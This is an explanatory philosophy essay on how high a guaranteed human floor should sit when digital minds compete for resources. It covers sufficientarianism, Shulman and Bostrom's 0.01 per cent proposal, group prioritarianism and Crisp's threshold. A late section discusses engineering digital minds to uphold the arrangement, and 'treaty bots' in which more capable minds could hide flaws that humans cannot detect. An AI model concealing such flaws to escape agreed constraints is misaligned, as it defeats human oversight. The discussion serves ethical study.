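# Bare survival or flourishing as the guaranteed human floor in a world with digital minds

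## What a guaranteed floor is and how high it can sit

A guaranteed floor is a level of provision that every human receives, whatever other beings could do with the same resources. Many theories of justice already include some minimum, for a world in which all the claimants are human. The prospect of digital minds, computer systems with minds whose interests might matter morally for their own sake, poses a new challenge to that minimum. Some might get far more good out of a unit of energy or money than any human can, and on many moral views that would give them the stronger claim to it. A floor keeps humans from losing everything to such claims, and its height determines how much they keep.

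Suppose a woman lives at a time when digital minds vastly outnumber people. A survival floor guarantees her food, clean water, shelter and medicine for life, whatever claims digital minds make on them. A flourishing floor guarantees all of that against the same claims, and also something worth doing, enough standing that others take her seriously, and room to develop. With only the survival floor, she might spend sixty years healthy, fed and idle. She might also do much better, since a floor is only a minimum, but nobody would owe her the rest. The flourishing floor requires more resources, and part of it, especially the standing, is hard to supply by delivering things to her.

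### Digital minds and the strength of their claims

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) adopts the definition that a being has moral status if it or its interests matter morally, to some degree, for its own sake. Kicking someone's dog wrongs the dog as well as the owner, while smashing someone's laptop wrongs only the owner. A digital mind would be a computer that could itself be wronged, as a dog or a human can.

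Digital minds are still largely hypothetical, according to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a forecast for the research group Rethink Priorities. Shiller counts systems by outward traits, such as lasting goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, and leaves open whether they feel anything. By this generous standard, there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the 95 per cent interval covers several orders of magnitude.

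*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes beings whose claims might exceed a human's. One kind, the super-beneficiary, turns resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency. The paper lists nine ways this could happen, and the simplest is needing fewer resources to stay alive. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, each month of human life uses energy that could have supported 120 months of digital life. Another way is speed. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a brain would live through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year, provided someone pays for the extra hardware.

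A super-patient is a being with higher moral status than a human, so the same pain counts for more when a super-patient suffers it than when a human does. Philosophers disagree about whether such a being is possible. Some hold that humans already have full moral status and nothing can have more, while others, including Shelly Kagan, think moral status comes in degrees and could exceed the human level. Shulman and Bostrom rely mostly on super-beneficiaries, because that argument needs only the weaker assumption that a digital mind could have the same moral status as a person.

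A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom's first definition treats a super-beneficiary as an individual, yet the first route on their list is fast reproduction, which concerns how many digital minds there are. A billion digital minds with ordinary human needs would together have enormous claims, even if none of them were a super-beneficiary. The objection seems fair. It matters most to people who doubt that many small gains can outweigh one person's large loss, since they would worry about a single very efficient being but much less about many beings that each stood to gain a little. A human floor has to hold whether the competing claims come from one such being or from many ordinary digital minds.

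### The doctrine of sufficiency

The philosophical theory closest to the idea of a floor is sufficientarianism, the family of views on which justice is centrally about everyone having enough. Its best-known statement is Harry Frankfurt's 1987 paper *Equality as a Moral Ideal*, which is about money. *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* (Timmer 2021) describes Frankfurt's view as being that a person has enough when she is content with the money she has, or when it would be reasonable for her to be. Frankfurt thought that if everyone had enough, it would be "of no moral consequence whether some had ...". This threshold can be higher than bare survival, because a person can be alive and healthy but still reasonably discontented with the money she has.

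Later writers, following a 2007 article by Paula Casal, divide the doctrine into two claims. The positive claim is that it matters morally that people have enough. The negative claim is that once they do, no further principle of distribution applies, so inequality above that level does not matter. The positive claim has supporters in almost every school of thought, and Timmer finds sufficiency thresholds in egalitarian, libertarian and republican theories.

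The negative claim is the contentious one. If everyone has enough and a government then taxes the people just above the line more heavily than it taxes billionaires, someone who accepts the negative claim cannot object on grounds of distributive justice. *Why not More Equality?*, a discussion of the philosopher Liam Shields's work, says that he rejects the negative claim because of cases like this and because it rules out such objections to huge inequalities. But an egalitarian who also dislikes poverty can accept the positive claim, so that claim alone is not a distinct theory. Shields therefore needed something to replace the negative claim.

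Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, proposed a weaker claim, that our reasons for benefiting people shift once they have enough. Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so for them our reasons to give someone slightly more weaken as that person has more, with no special point along the way. For Shields, the rate at which these reasons weaken changes abruptly at the threshold. For example, their weight might fall by one point per unit up to the threshold and by three points per unit after it. People above the threshold still have claims, some of which may be weighty.

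In *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, Timmer (2021) takes one possible explanation for the break from Shields, which is that some reasons for helping people stop applying above the threshold. If the reason for helping someone is that she lives in poverty, it no longer applies once she escapes poverty, though other reasons may remain. Another explanation is that one reason may weaken as a person gets more while a second keeps the same weight, and the threshold is the point at which the second becomes stronger. Timmer adds that a single reason can also produce a threshold. Equality of opportunity requires that nobody be too poor to take up opportunities and that people above that level not be too unequal, so it leads to different rules on either side of the line.

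For a human who shares the world with super-beneficiaries, the negative claim and the shift claim may differ less than they seem to. Under the negative claim, she has no further claim of distributive justice once she has enough. Under the shift claim, she keeps some claims, but they lose the special weight that her shortfall gave them, and a super-beneficiary would usually gain more from the same resources. Most of what she can count on therefore lies at or below the threshold, unless her remaining claims rest on equality, which does not depend on who would gain more.

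### Height, strength and coverage

How high a floor is, how strongly it binds and whom it covers can vary independently, though they are easy to confuse. A high floor that gives way whenever digital minds have enough to gain may leave a human with less than a low floor that never gives way.

A floor set at the calories a body needs to stay alive is absolute, because what one person needs does not depend on how much anyone else eats. A floor set at half the median income is relative. Among humans, a relative floor rises as most people get richer, but it could fall if digital minds are counted in the population. If a hundred humans have incomes of 100 and nine hundred digital minds live comfortably on 2, the median income is 2 and the floor is 1. Anyone who proposes a relative floor for humans therefore has to specify which group it is measured against.

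"Height" is also a slightly misleading word, since food and social standing do not obviously lie on one scale. Timmer distinguishes theories that put several thresholds on a single scale from theories that set a separate threshold for each of several goods. A flourishing floor could be either a higher level of overall well-being than the survival floor, or the same threshold for food and medicine with further thresholds for activity and social standing. A theory can also combine a survival threshold that almost nothing overrides with a flourishing threshold that is easier to override.

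How strongly a threshold protects people depends on what can outweigh a shortfall below it. Suppose a human is just below the threshold, and some resources could either raise her well-being by 1 unit or raise that of some digital minds, who all have enough already, by 500 units in total. Under absolute priority, any gain below the threshold outweighs every gain above it, so she would get the resources even if the digital minds stood to gain 500 million units. Under weighted priority, a gain below the threshold counts extra by some finite amount, so she would get the resources if her gain counted 1,000 times over, but not if it counted 100 times over. Absolute priority gives firmer protection, but it has some implausible results when the gains above the threshold become very large.

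There is a further complication when resources will not stretch to bring every human up to the line. Timmer considers four people and a threshold of 10:

| | First person | Second person | Third person | Fourth person | Number below 10 | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution A | 9 | 9 | 50 | 500 | 2 | 2 |
| Distribution B | 1 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 1 | 9 |

B is better if the aim is for as many people as possible to have enough, though it achieves this by leaving the first person with almost nothing. A is better if the aim is to keep the total shortfall small. Neither meets a guarantee to every human, and a government that had promised one would need to know which failure is worse.

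Coverage gets less attention as long as every candidate is human. Shulman and Bostrom use the example of a universal basic income to show what happens when digital minds are eligible too. To put numbers on their example, suppose a state has a budget that pays 1,000 humans exactly what they need to live. It then opens the same budget, in equal shares, to 1,000 digital minds, whose number doubles every month. After ten months there are 1,024,000 digital minds, and each share has fallen to about a thousandth of what a human needs, although nobody decided that humans should have less to live on. Dividing the budget by benefit instead of equally doesn't help humans either, because the money then goes to digital minds, which can live for a year on what a human needs for a day.

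A floor for humans alone avoids this, but it needs a defence. Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any arrangement against a principle of substrate non-discrimination, which holds that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. A faithful emulation of the woman's brain would then have her moral status but, under a humans-only floor, none of her protection. Shulman and Bostrom allow that practical differences, such as the ease of copying software, can justify different rules for beings of equal status. A defender of a humans-only floor must identify such a difference or argue openly that communities may favour their own members. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people once used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans.

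### What a floor can cost digital minds

The most familiar drawback of a guaranteed floor is that it uses energy, land, hardware and money that digital minds could have used. The share it takes depends on how high the floor sits and how rich the world is. A fixed ration of food is a smaller share of a larger economy, and Shulman and Bostrom imagine a future so wealthy that humans could do very well on 0.01 per cent of all resources. Even that share might be enough to run a great many digital minds. In a poor or crowded world, the same ration of food could take a large part of the available resources.

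Guaranteeing a floor might also mean closing some roles and offices to digital minds. If a flourishing floor includes work that matters, a human might have to be given a post that a digital mind would fill better. If it includes a say in how society runs, digital minds might even be denied votes. A survival floor partly shares this problem. Shulman and Bostrom point out that, under ordinary democratic principles, digital minds who formed an enormous majority would have a right to political control, including control over transfer payments and property law. They could then vote to abolish the floor, so protecting it would take either some limit on their power or a majority of digital minds who wanted to keep it.

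Economic growth does less to reduce this second harm, because even a richer country has only one head of government and not everyone can rank above others. Exclusion from such positions might harm a digital mind with human ambitions as much as it would harm a human, but it might do little harm to one with no wish to govern.

Finally, a floor can require limits on the number of digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman think a universal safety net would require regulating reproduction in the short run, because software can multiply so quickly. Shulman and Bostrom outline some possible rules. Creators might have to post a bond large enough to meet the needs of the minds they make, or apply for permits under a quota, and someone who copied themselves might have to share one vote with the copies. They ask whether humans would accept such rules if they could produce a baby every few minutes from garden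 waste, and think human societies would likely adopt some. The limits matter most when the floor covers digital minds too, since every new copy then draws on the fund. If the floor covers only humans, the copies don't draw on the fund, but they could still outvote the humans.

It is harder to say who bears this burden than who bears the other two. Existing digital minds who want copies or descendants clearly do. Whether minds that are never created lose anything is a question in population ethics. If good new lives add value, a cap on numbers could be by far the largest burden of a human floor. If morality is about making people happy and not about making happy people, in Jan Narveson's phrase, those missing lives are no loss to anyone. Some limits would be needed even without a human floor. Bostrom and Shulman would also regulate copying to stop firms and states from creating minds whose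 lives would go badly.

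## The proposal to leave humans 0.01 per cent of resources

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. They expect an economy full of digital workers to be so productive that humans could flourish on a ten-thousandth of it. If so, it would hardly matter how high the floor was set, since even a generous one would take very little from digital minds. But the proposal fixes only humanity's total share, so how well it works as a floor for each human depends on the size of the economy, the number of humans and how they divide their share.

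### Why digital minds' claims could be so large

Besides being cheap to run and fast, a digital mind might enjoy life more than a human can. Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary reason for this. A few moments in a fire can cost an animal all its future offspring, while a single meal gains it little, so natural selection favoured intense pain more than intense pleasure. An engineer could build a mind without that imbalance, and without the boredom that dulls human pleasures. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, the engineer could give the mind wants that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that someone press a particular red button at least once. If it consists in goods like knowledge and friendship, a digital mind might know far more than a human and maintain more friendships for longer.

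These possibilities rely on different accounts of well-being, so rejecting one account doesn't rule out super-beneficiaries. But some may be harder to achieve than they look. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* raises the worry that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it. That mind could still be a super-beneficiary if pleasure is all that matters, but it might do worse than an ordinary human if a good life needs a balance of different goods.

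In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025, including philosophers, forecasters and researchers on AI and digital minds. To gauge how much super-beneficiaries would matter in practice, they asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system built by 2040. Respondents then estimated what share of all digital minds' welfare would come, ten years later, from minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The most common answer was zero, the median was 7.5 per cent and the mean was 23.1 per cent. Sceptics thought that companies would have little commercial reason to build such minds, or that welfare might not grow in step with computing power. Some others argued that even a few such minds could account for most of the total. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents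 people who think digital minds likely or important, which if anything gives the scepticism more weight.

This is only modest reassurance for humans, because the survey question was about capacity, whereas Shulman and Bostrom's argument depends on efficiency. A mind with no more than a human's capacity for welfare would still be a super-beneficiary if it took a hundredth of the resources to run. The median forecasts in the same survey were that digital minds would match the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind. On those forecasts, the pressure on a human floor would come mostly from large numbers of minds with fairly ordinary capacities.

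### Sharing a basic income

If a basic income is divided equally among everyone, including digital minds, the number of recipients alone can push each payment below what a human needs to live. If the number of digital minds doubles every month, making the budget ten times larger delays the shortfall by less than four months.

New digital minds might also work and pay tax, which would enlarge the budget. But Shulman and Bostrom worry that digital minds could keep multiplying until their wages only just covered the cost of running them, leaving nothing in those wages to tax. Competition would also lower human wages, possibly below the cost of staying alive, so humans would need the stipend most as it shrank. The state could still tax the owners of land, energy and hardware, but without a limit on copying, the number of claimants could outgrow that revenue too.

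The forum post objects that fairness does not require equal payments. Many welfare states pay disabled people benefits that others don't receive, and few people consider this unfair. If humans need more than digital minds do to survive, a state could pay them more on the same grounds.

To test this objection, suppose a human needs 1,000 units a year, a digital mind needs 10, and the state has 2 million units for 1,000 humans and 9,000 digital minds. Equal payments give everyone 200 units, so the humans starve while each digital mind gets twenty times what it needs. Payments according to need total only 1.09 million units, and everyone lives. Paying according to need seems a much better reading of equality, and it requires no special treatment for humans.

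But it stops working once there are more than 100,000 digital minds, because the budget can no longer meet everyone's needs. From then on, the money that keeps one human alive could keep 100 digital minds running. A state that still pays humans first is prioritising them, not just compensating them for higher costs. It must either defend that priority or stop the digital population from growing so large.

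### A bargain made before anyone knows who will win

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources. Policy A gives everything to humans, policy B gives everything to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. They estimate that C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B for a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of well-being. They think C may be at least 90 per cent as desirable as A from an ordinary human point of view.

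The utilitarian figure follows if super-beneficiaries get the same well-being from every unit of resources, because losing a ten-thousandth of the resources then reduces their total well-being by a ten-thousandth. The human figure depends on an assumption about how much extra wealth benefits people who are already rich. Shulman and Bostrom don't spell out that assumption, a complaint made in the forum post.

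A common assumption is that each tenfold rise in income adds the same amount to well-being. Suppose it adds one point, and well-being is zero at subsistence. Moving from A to C divides human income by 10,000, which lowers well-being by four points however rich humans are under A. For four points to be only a tenth of the total, humans would need 40 points under A, and so an income of 10^40 times subsistence, which is absurd even for the far future. The claim is much more plausible if human well-being has a ceiling. If an income of m times subsistence takes someone 1 − 1/m of the way to the ceiling, ten times subsistence takes them 90 per cent of the way.

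So the 90 per cent figure seems to need something like a ceiling, and Bostrom has expressed doubts about that. The forum post cites his earlier paper *Astronomical Waste*, which suggested that an advanced civilisation might invent new and very resource-intensive ways for humans to live well. Someone who only wants a secure floor needs to know what her share of the 0.01 per cent will provide, and can ignore how it compares with humans owning everything.

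There is also reason to agree early to C, which leaves humans 0.01 per cent of resources and gives digital minds the rest. Suppose that without an agreement, humans getting everything (A) and digital minds getting everything (B) are equally likely. A total utilitarian would value that gamble at about half of B, and C at 99.99 per cent of B. Someone who cared only about humans would value the gamble at half of A, and C at 90 per cent of A. Both should agree to C, and the second person would have reason to refuse only if she were more than 90 per cent sure of getting A. Shulman and Bostrom add that C hedges against moral error and is a way to respect people's different moral views.

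Once super-beneficiaries hold all the power, they would give up very little by leaving humans 0.01 per cent of resources, but they would no longer need that arrangement to protect themselves. Shulman and Bostrom accept that it is easier to describe a future in which both sides do well than to keep one side from trampling the other afterwards.

### What 0.01 per cent would buy

At today's level of output, policy C would be a disaster for humans. The share of output that a floor requires is

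s = N × c / Y

where N is the number of humans, c is the yearly cost of the floor for one person, and Y is total yearly output. According to the World Bank's *ICP 2021*, the 176 economies in its price comparison produced $152.4 trillion in 2021, measured in purchasing-power terms, which adjust for price differences between countries. Humans number roughly 8 billion. A ten-thousandth of that output, divided among them, comes to $1.91 each for the whole year.

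For a survival floor, the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) gives $3.00 per person per day, in the same 2021 prices. The World Bank took the median of 23 low-income countries' national poverty lines, which was Burkina Faso's $3.04, and rounded it. Such lines typically cover basic food, clothing and shelter, so a floor that also kept people healthy would probably cost more. The World Bank also publishes a line of $8.30 a day, which is typical of upper-middle-income countries. Neither line is generous, so the table adds an illustrative floor of $50,000 a year.

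| Floor per person | Yearly cost for 8 billion people | Share of 2021 output | Growth in output before 0.01% covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 a day | $8.8 trillion | 5.7% | 575-fold |
| $8.30 a day | $24.2 trillion | 15.9% | 1,590-fold |
| $50,000 a year | $400 trillion | 262% | 26,200-fold |

The generous floor requires about 46 times as much growth as the survival floor. Average output per person has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year for decades, according to Our World in Data (2025). At that rate, with a constant human population, 0.01 per cent would pay for the survival floor about 320 years after 2021 and the generous one after about 510. If digital workers made output double every year, the waits would be about nine and fifteen years. Shulman and Bostrom clearly have growth that fast or much faster in mind, and then the height of the floor matters far less than whether the growth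 happens.

Even if humanity's share is large enough to support everyone, it doesn't guarantee anything to any particular person. Humans today have practically all the resources that anyone controls, and the cheapest floor in the table would take less than 6 per cent of output, yet the World Bank estimates that about 838 million people were living below the $3.00 line in 2022. Most humans could still starve with C in force if a few families owned all of humanity's 0.01 per cent.

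In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman come closer to naming a floor. They list three minimum levels for humans in a good outcome, and think the case for each is weaker than for the one before:

- Everyone should have access to at least a "fantastically good life", including the option of developing into something more than human.
- Everyone should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe.
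- Humanity as it now exists should control a significant fraction of all natural resources and wealth, for example 10 per cent, with broad distribution.

Only the first of these specifies how well a person must live, and it's a flourishing floor by any standard. The second fixes each person's share at a quadrillionth of the accessible universe. For 8 billion people, that adds up to 0.0008 per cent, about a twelfth of what C would give humans, though each share might still be an enormous fortune. The 10 per cent in the third is a thousand times humanity's share under C. Bostrom and Shulman describe all three as minimum levels, but if the accessible universe turned out to be less useful than expected, the second and third would give people less to live on, while the first would still require that everyone live extremely well.

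### If digital populations grow to the limit

All of this assumes that growth makes human necessities more affordable. But digital minds might multiply until energy, land or raw materials ran short. Human necessities could then become more expensive even if total output were enormous.

Suppose output has grown 1,000-fold. Humanity's 0.01 per cent is now worth $15.2 trillion, or $1,905 per person per year, which is more than the $1,095 needed to reach the $3.00-a-day poverty line. If competition from digital minds then tripled the price of food and shelter relative to everything else, survival would cost $3,285 a year, and the same share would no longer cover it. A state committed to the floor would have to raise humanity's share to about 0.017 per cent, whereas a state committed to C would let people go hungry. A government could avoid this by guaranteeing a certain amount of goods such as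 food and housing, and letting the share adjust.

Digital minds also give up more for the same floor when the world is crowded. In a world with plenty of unused resources, feeding humans might only make some digital projects start a little later. In a crowded world that supports a trillion digital minds, 0.01 per cent of resources could sustain another 100 million, and raising the share to 0.017 per cent would displace about 70 million more. It is debatable whether minds lose anything by never being created, but the loss would be much clearer if the state had to switch off minds that already existed.

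Many digital minds could well die after very short lives, even though they were psychologically mature and could have lived much longer. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to make owners delete older minds and run newer versions on the same hardware. If dying young is a serious deprivation, a mind facing deletion has a strong claim to whatever would keep it running, perhaps stronger than a human's claim to a more interesting job. Its claim is less clearly stronger than that of a human who would otherwise starve. So when many minds compete for resources, a guarantee of human flourishing is much harder to defend than a guarantee of survival.

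### A moral theory that produces a share

Shulman and Bostrom offer 0.01 per cent as an illustration and don't derive it from a theory. Group prioritarianism, a more recent view in population ethics, yields very similar numbers. It starts from the observation that most familiar theories favour replacing humans with super-beneficiaries.

Replacing one happy human, with a well-being of 1, with ten super-beneficiaries, each with a well-being of 100, raises total well-being from 1 to 1,000 and also raises the average. Ordinary prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, for example by adding up the square roots of each individual's well-being. The human then contributes 1 and the super-beneficiaries contribute 10 × √100 = 100, so the replacement still counts as an improvement. If such replacements are repeated often enough, no humans remain.

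Group prioritarianism applies the same idea to groups. It adds up the well-being of all humans and of all super-beneficiaries separately, then gives extra well-being less weight the more a group already has. When the super-beneficiaries' total is enormous, adding to it counts for little, so a smaller gain for humans can count for more.

Let x be the percentage of resources that goes to humans and y the percentage that goes to super-beneficiaries, who get 1,000 times as much well-being from each unit. If the value of a group's well-being is its square root, the task is to maximise

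√(1000y) + √x, with x + y = 100.

At the best division, moving a little from one group to the other makes no difference to the sum, so the two marginal values are equal:

√1000 / (2√y) = 1 / (2√x).

This gives y = 1000x, so x = 100/1001, or about 0.1 per cent. If super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient, the same steps give humans about 0.01 per cent, which is the share under policy C.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on using the square root. With a logarithm, the sum becomes log(1000) + log(y) + log(x). The efficiency of super-beneficiaries is now a constant that has no effect on the best division, and each group gets half. Other functions fit the basic idea as well, and their results differ even more:

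| Value of a group's total well-being, w | Human share if super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient | Human share if they are 10,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| w to the power ¾ | 0.0000001% | 0.0000000001% |
| √w | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| w to the power ¼ | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| log w | 50% | 50% |
| −1/w | 96.9% | 99.0% |

The basic idea of being fair to groups does not determine which row is right, so someone who already had a view about how much humans should get could choose the function to match.

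A further problem for anyone who wants a floor is that none of these formulas includes a measure of human need. The best share is the same in a poor world as in one 10,000 times richer, and the same for a million humans as for ten billion. With the square root and 1,000-fold efficiency, humans get 0.1 per cent. At 2021 output, this would be about $19 a year for each of 8 billion people, too little to keep them alive.

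Adding a floor means maximising the same sum on the condition that x is at least the share the floor requires. If that share is below 0.1 per cent, humans get 0.1 per cent anyway. If it is higher, they get exactly the required share, because every further unit would do more good elsewhere. At 2021 output, the $3.00 floor would raise humanity's share from 0.1 to 5.7 per cent, and super-beneficiaries would lose about 5.7 per cent of their well-being. Overall value, measured by the square-root formula, would fall by only about 2 per cent. Once output had grown about 58-fold, the floor would require 0.1 per cent of output and would no longer affect the division. A floor of $50,000 would be impossible at first and would affect the division until output had grown about 2,600-fold.

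Group prioritarianism also needs an account of what counts as a group. If every individual forms a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if humans and super-beneficiaries form one large group, it becomes a theory about total well-being. It is also unclear which group includes someone who scanned her brain and now runs on a computer. Because the theory gives priority to groups, it can favour a well-off member of a small group over badly off members of a very large one. A floor that everyone can rely on has to protect individuals, so it would need a separate justification.

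### Whether favouring humans is discrimination

Shulman and Bostrom consider several ways to defend special protection for humans against the charge of discrimination. Their arguments support floors of different heights.

One argument for the proposal rests on moral uncertainty. Someone might think that the best use of resources is probably to create super-beneficiaries, but also take seriously the view that people who already exist come first. Shulman and Bostrom think the more plausible response is to set aside at least some resources for existing humans. They acknowledge that another way of handling uncertainty leads to spending everything on super-beneficiaries, even if one thinks this probably isn't the best use, presumably because so much would be at stake if it were. The argument for setting something aside is persuasive when the amount is 0.01 per cent, since digital minds lose so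 little. It's weaker when a flourishing floor would take a sixth of all resources, and moral uncertainty doesn't determine how high the floor should be.

Another argument appeals to community. States are more generous to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners who would benefit more, and most people accept this. Perhaps it is also acceptable for humans to favour one another. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could also belong to the community, as advisers, administrators, factory workers or personal assistants. Someone might have much closer ties to a digital mind she has worked with for years than to a human on another continent. The argument therefore supports a floor for members of each community, which would include some digital minds and leave out many humans.

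Shulman and Bostrom also mention contractarian theories, which hold that fair terms reflect what each side could get by bargaining. Humans could claim a large share while they were more powerful than digital minds. The same reasoning would let digital minds take that share away once they became more powerful, when humans would most need a floor.

The analogy with minorities who are costly to support seems more promising. Shulman and Bostrom list the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. These examples don't all support the same conclusion. People pay for a royal family out of tradition or affection, and could stop without wronging it very much. They support disabled people because those people have claims of their own, which higher costs don't weaken. If humans are in a similar position to disabled people, they should get what they need even though digital minds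 need fewer resources to stay alive.

This reply also answers much of the charge of discrimination, because it applies to anyone whose needs take more resources to meet. A digital mind on old, inefficient hardware would be entitled to extra support for the same reason a human would. Suppose the woman with the guaranteed floor has an exact emulation that needs a hundredth as much energy. Giving the emulation a hundredth of her energy would treat them equally, but giving it nothing would discriminate against it.

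But needs can justify a higher floor for humans only if digital minds get the same floor. If humans are entitled to meaningful activity and room to develop, so is the emulation, and so is any digital mind with similar interests. Y must then cover a flourishing life for all of these minds as well as for humans. Guaranteeing flourishing only to humans would need some other defence. A super-beneficiary may need very little but have a great deal to gain. If its interests conflict with a human's, a principle of meeting needs favours the human, while a principle of maximising benefit favours the super-beneficiary. The analogy with disability can't establish which principle is correct. Super-patients would be a harder case still, because their higher moral status might make their needs count for more.

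One could escape the whole charge by denying that digital minds have interests. The forum post points out that the principle of substrate non-discrimination allows this, because it applies only to beings with the same conscious experience. Someone who believes that nothing without biological neurons can be conscious could accept the principle and still give digital minds nothing. A human floor would then involve no moral loss, but only if the belief about consciousness is true.

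### Designing digital minds to accept the floor

Even if humans are entitled to their floor, they would need digital minds, who might far outnumber them, to keep providing it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement and will design their successors to want the same.

Designing digital minds to want to look after humans sounds like manipulation. Many people would object to parents who genetically engineered a child to be devoted to them, even if the child grew up grateful. Shulman and Bostrom reply that digital minds differ in two ways. Parents can leave a child's genes to chance, but a programmer has to give a digital mind some set of goals, so there may be no neutral option. An engineered child might also suffer because its other desires conflict with the devotion. An engineer might build a digital mind without that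 conflict, or give it only a mild preference for looking after humans that left it free to pursue its own interests.

The second reply seems to show only that the digital minds would be content. Bostrom and Shulman say elsewhere that informed consent doesn't reliably protect an AI when the consent was engineered, and they worry about very compliant minds copying themselves into an exploited underclass. That worry is less serious if the minds give up only 0.01 per cent of resources and their lives go well, but more serious if a flourishing floor also requires them to stay out of public office or go without the vote, because designers would then be making minds who accept a lower social position.

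Bostrom and Shulman also consider enforcing agreements with "treaty bots", AI systems built to uphold a treaty or constitution permanently. Both sides could build one together, but this fails if either side can't detect a flaw the other has hidden in it. Humans probably couldn't detect flaws hidden by much more intelligent minds. Alternatively, the less capable side could design the bot and the more capable side could inspect it, provided the less capable side can build one that is good enough.

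The agreement would have to be exceptionally stable in either case, because digital minds might go through a thousand years of history before a human child is old enough to walk. If wars, revolutions and confiscations happened as often in those years as they have in human history, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifetime.

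## Crisp's threshold of eighty good years

A share of resources, whatever its size, doesn't specify how well someone has to live to have enough. In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, Roger Crisp (2003) proposes a threshold that depends only on how good a life is. He argues that badly off people have a special claim to help until they have enough, and that about eighty years of high-quality life is enough for anyone. This is much closer to a flourishing floor than to a survival floor. But Crisp's threshold applies to every kind of being, so a badly off digital mind would have the same special claim as a badly off human.

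### The Beverly Hills case

Crisp arrives at a threshold by rejecting two better-known views. Egalitarians who think inequality is bad in itself must say that a world where everyone has a well-being of 9 is in one way better than a world where half the people are at 99 and half at 100, even though the equal world is worse for everybody. Prioritarians avoid this because they consider how badly off people are, not how they compare with others. But prioritarianism can favour well-off people over people in misery if enough of the well-off stand to gain a little. In Crisp's example, ten people have a well-being of 1 and 15,000 have 98. He gives the step from 1 to 2 a weight of 100, the next step 99, and so on. Raising the ten people from 1 to 51 is then worth 37,750, while giving each of the 15,000 a very good chocolate, which takes them from 98 to 99, is worth 45,000.

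A prioritarian could try to fix this by giving less weight to the number of people who benefit when those people are well off. Crisp thinks this fails in his Beverly Hills case, where ten Rich people are at 80 and 10,000 Super-rich people are at 90. A supply of fine wine could raise everyone in either group, but not both, by 2 units. If numbers count for little enough at that level, the ten Rich should get the wine, which Crisp finds absurd. He concludes that once people are doing well enough, being worse off than someone else gives them no priority.

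Larry Temkin, a defender of egalitarianism, suspected that readers were reacting to the groups' wealth. Very rich people may all be about equally happy, and in a world with so much poverty neither group seems to deserve free wine. Crisp (2003), in *Egalitarianism and Compassion*, replied that the numbers stand for well-being and that the case is not set in our world.

Crisp explains why priority stops by using Adam Smith's idea of an impartial spectator, who imagines being in each person's position and takes nobody's side. A merely benevolent spectator would add up everyone's well-being, as utilitarians do, but a compassionate one would care more about people the worse off they were. Crisp sees compassion as a response to a lack, so it ends when someone has enough. Non-trivial benefits to people below that point get absolute priority over benefits to people above it. Below the threshold,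 a benefit matters more the worse off the recipients are, the more recipients there are and the larger the benefit is. The spectator is still benevolent towards people above the threshold, and Crisp thinks that maximising their well-being is one plausible policy.

Crisp thinks compassion can extend to people whose needs are already met. He imagines a society of flourishing rich people and a very poor minority who have everything they need. He thinks compassion would still favour some transfers to the poor, so a survival threshold would be too low. He then asks whether the threshold should be much higher if the universe contained trillions of beings who were far better off than anyone on Earth. He is unsure, but his intuition is that about eighty good years on Earth would be "enough, and plausibly more than enough, for any being".

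Those trillions of beings resemble Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries. If Crisp is right, humans don't become badly off just because such beings exist, and a super-beneficiary that already has enough has no special claim to more. But he offers the eighty-year figure as an intuition, without arguing for it.

It is also unclear how to count the years. If they are subjective, a digital mind running a thousand times faster than a human brain would have its eighty years in about 29 days, and its claim to keep running would then lose its special weight. An 85-year-old human who has lived well would also have had enough, and might lose her special claim to food. Crisp avoids that result by considering a being's present condition as well as its whole life. He imagines a woman whose life has gone extremely well but who is now dying in pain, and thinks compassion favours relieving her pain over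 giving a small lasting benefit to someone whose life has been much worse. A hungry 85-year-old would presumably have a claim for the same reason. It is less clear that a healthy but idle 85-year-old would, so people who had already lived well might keep little more than a survival floor.

### Absolute priority and the headcount rule

Cato (2024), in *Sufficientarianism and incommensurability*, gives a formal version of Crisp's view. Let wᵢ be the well-being of individual i in one distribution, vᵢ the same individual's well-being in another, and θ the threshold. The first distribution is better if

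Σ min{g(wᵢ), g(θ)} > Σ min{g(vᵢ), g(θ)}.

The function g rises more and more slowly, like the square root, which gives extra weight to the worse off. Taking the minimum caps each individual's contribution at g(θ). Gains above the threshold add nothing to the sum, so no gain there, however large, can outweigh a gain below it. If two distributions have equal sums, total well-being can break the tie, as Crisp suggests for people above the threshold. *Critical‐level Sufficientarianism* (Kamaga, Cato and Bossert, 2021) provides a foundation for a class of related principles, which depend on individuals' gains and losses measured from the threshold.

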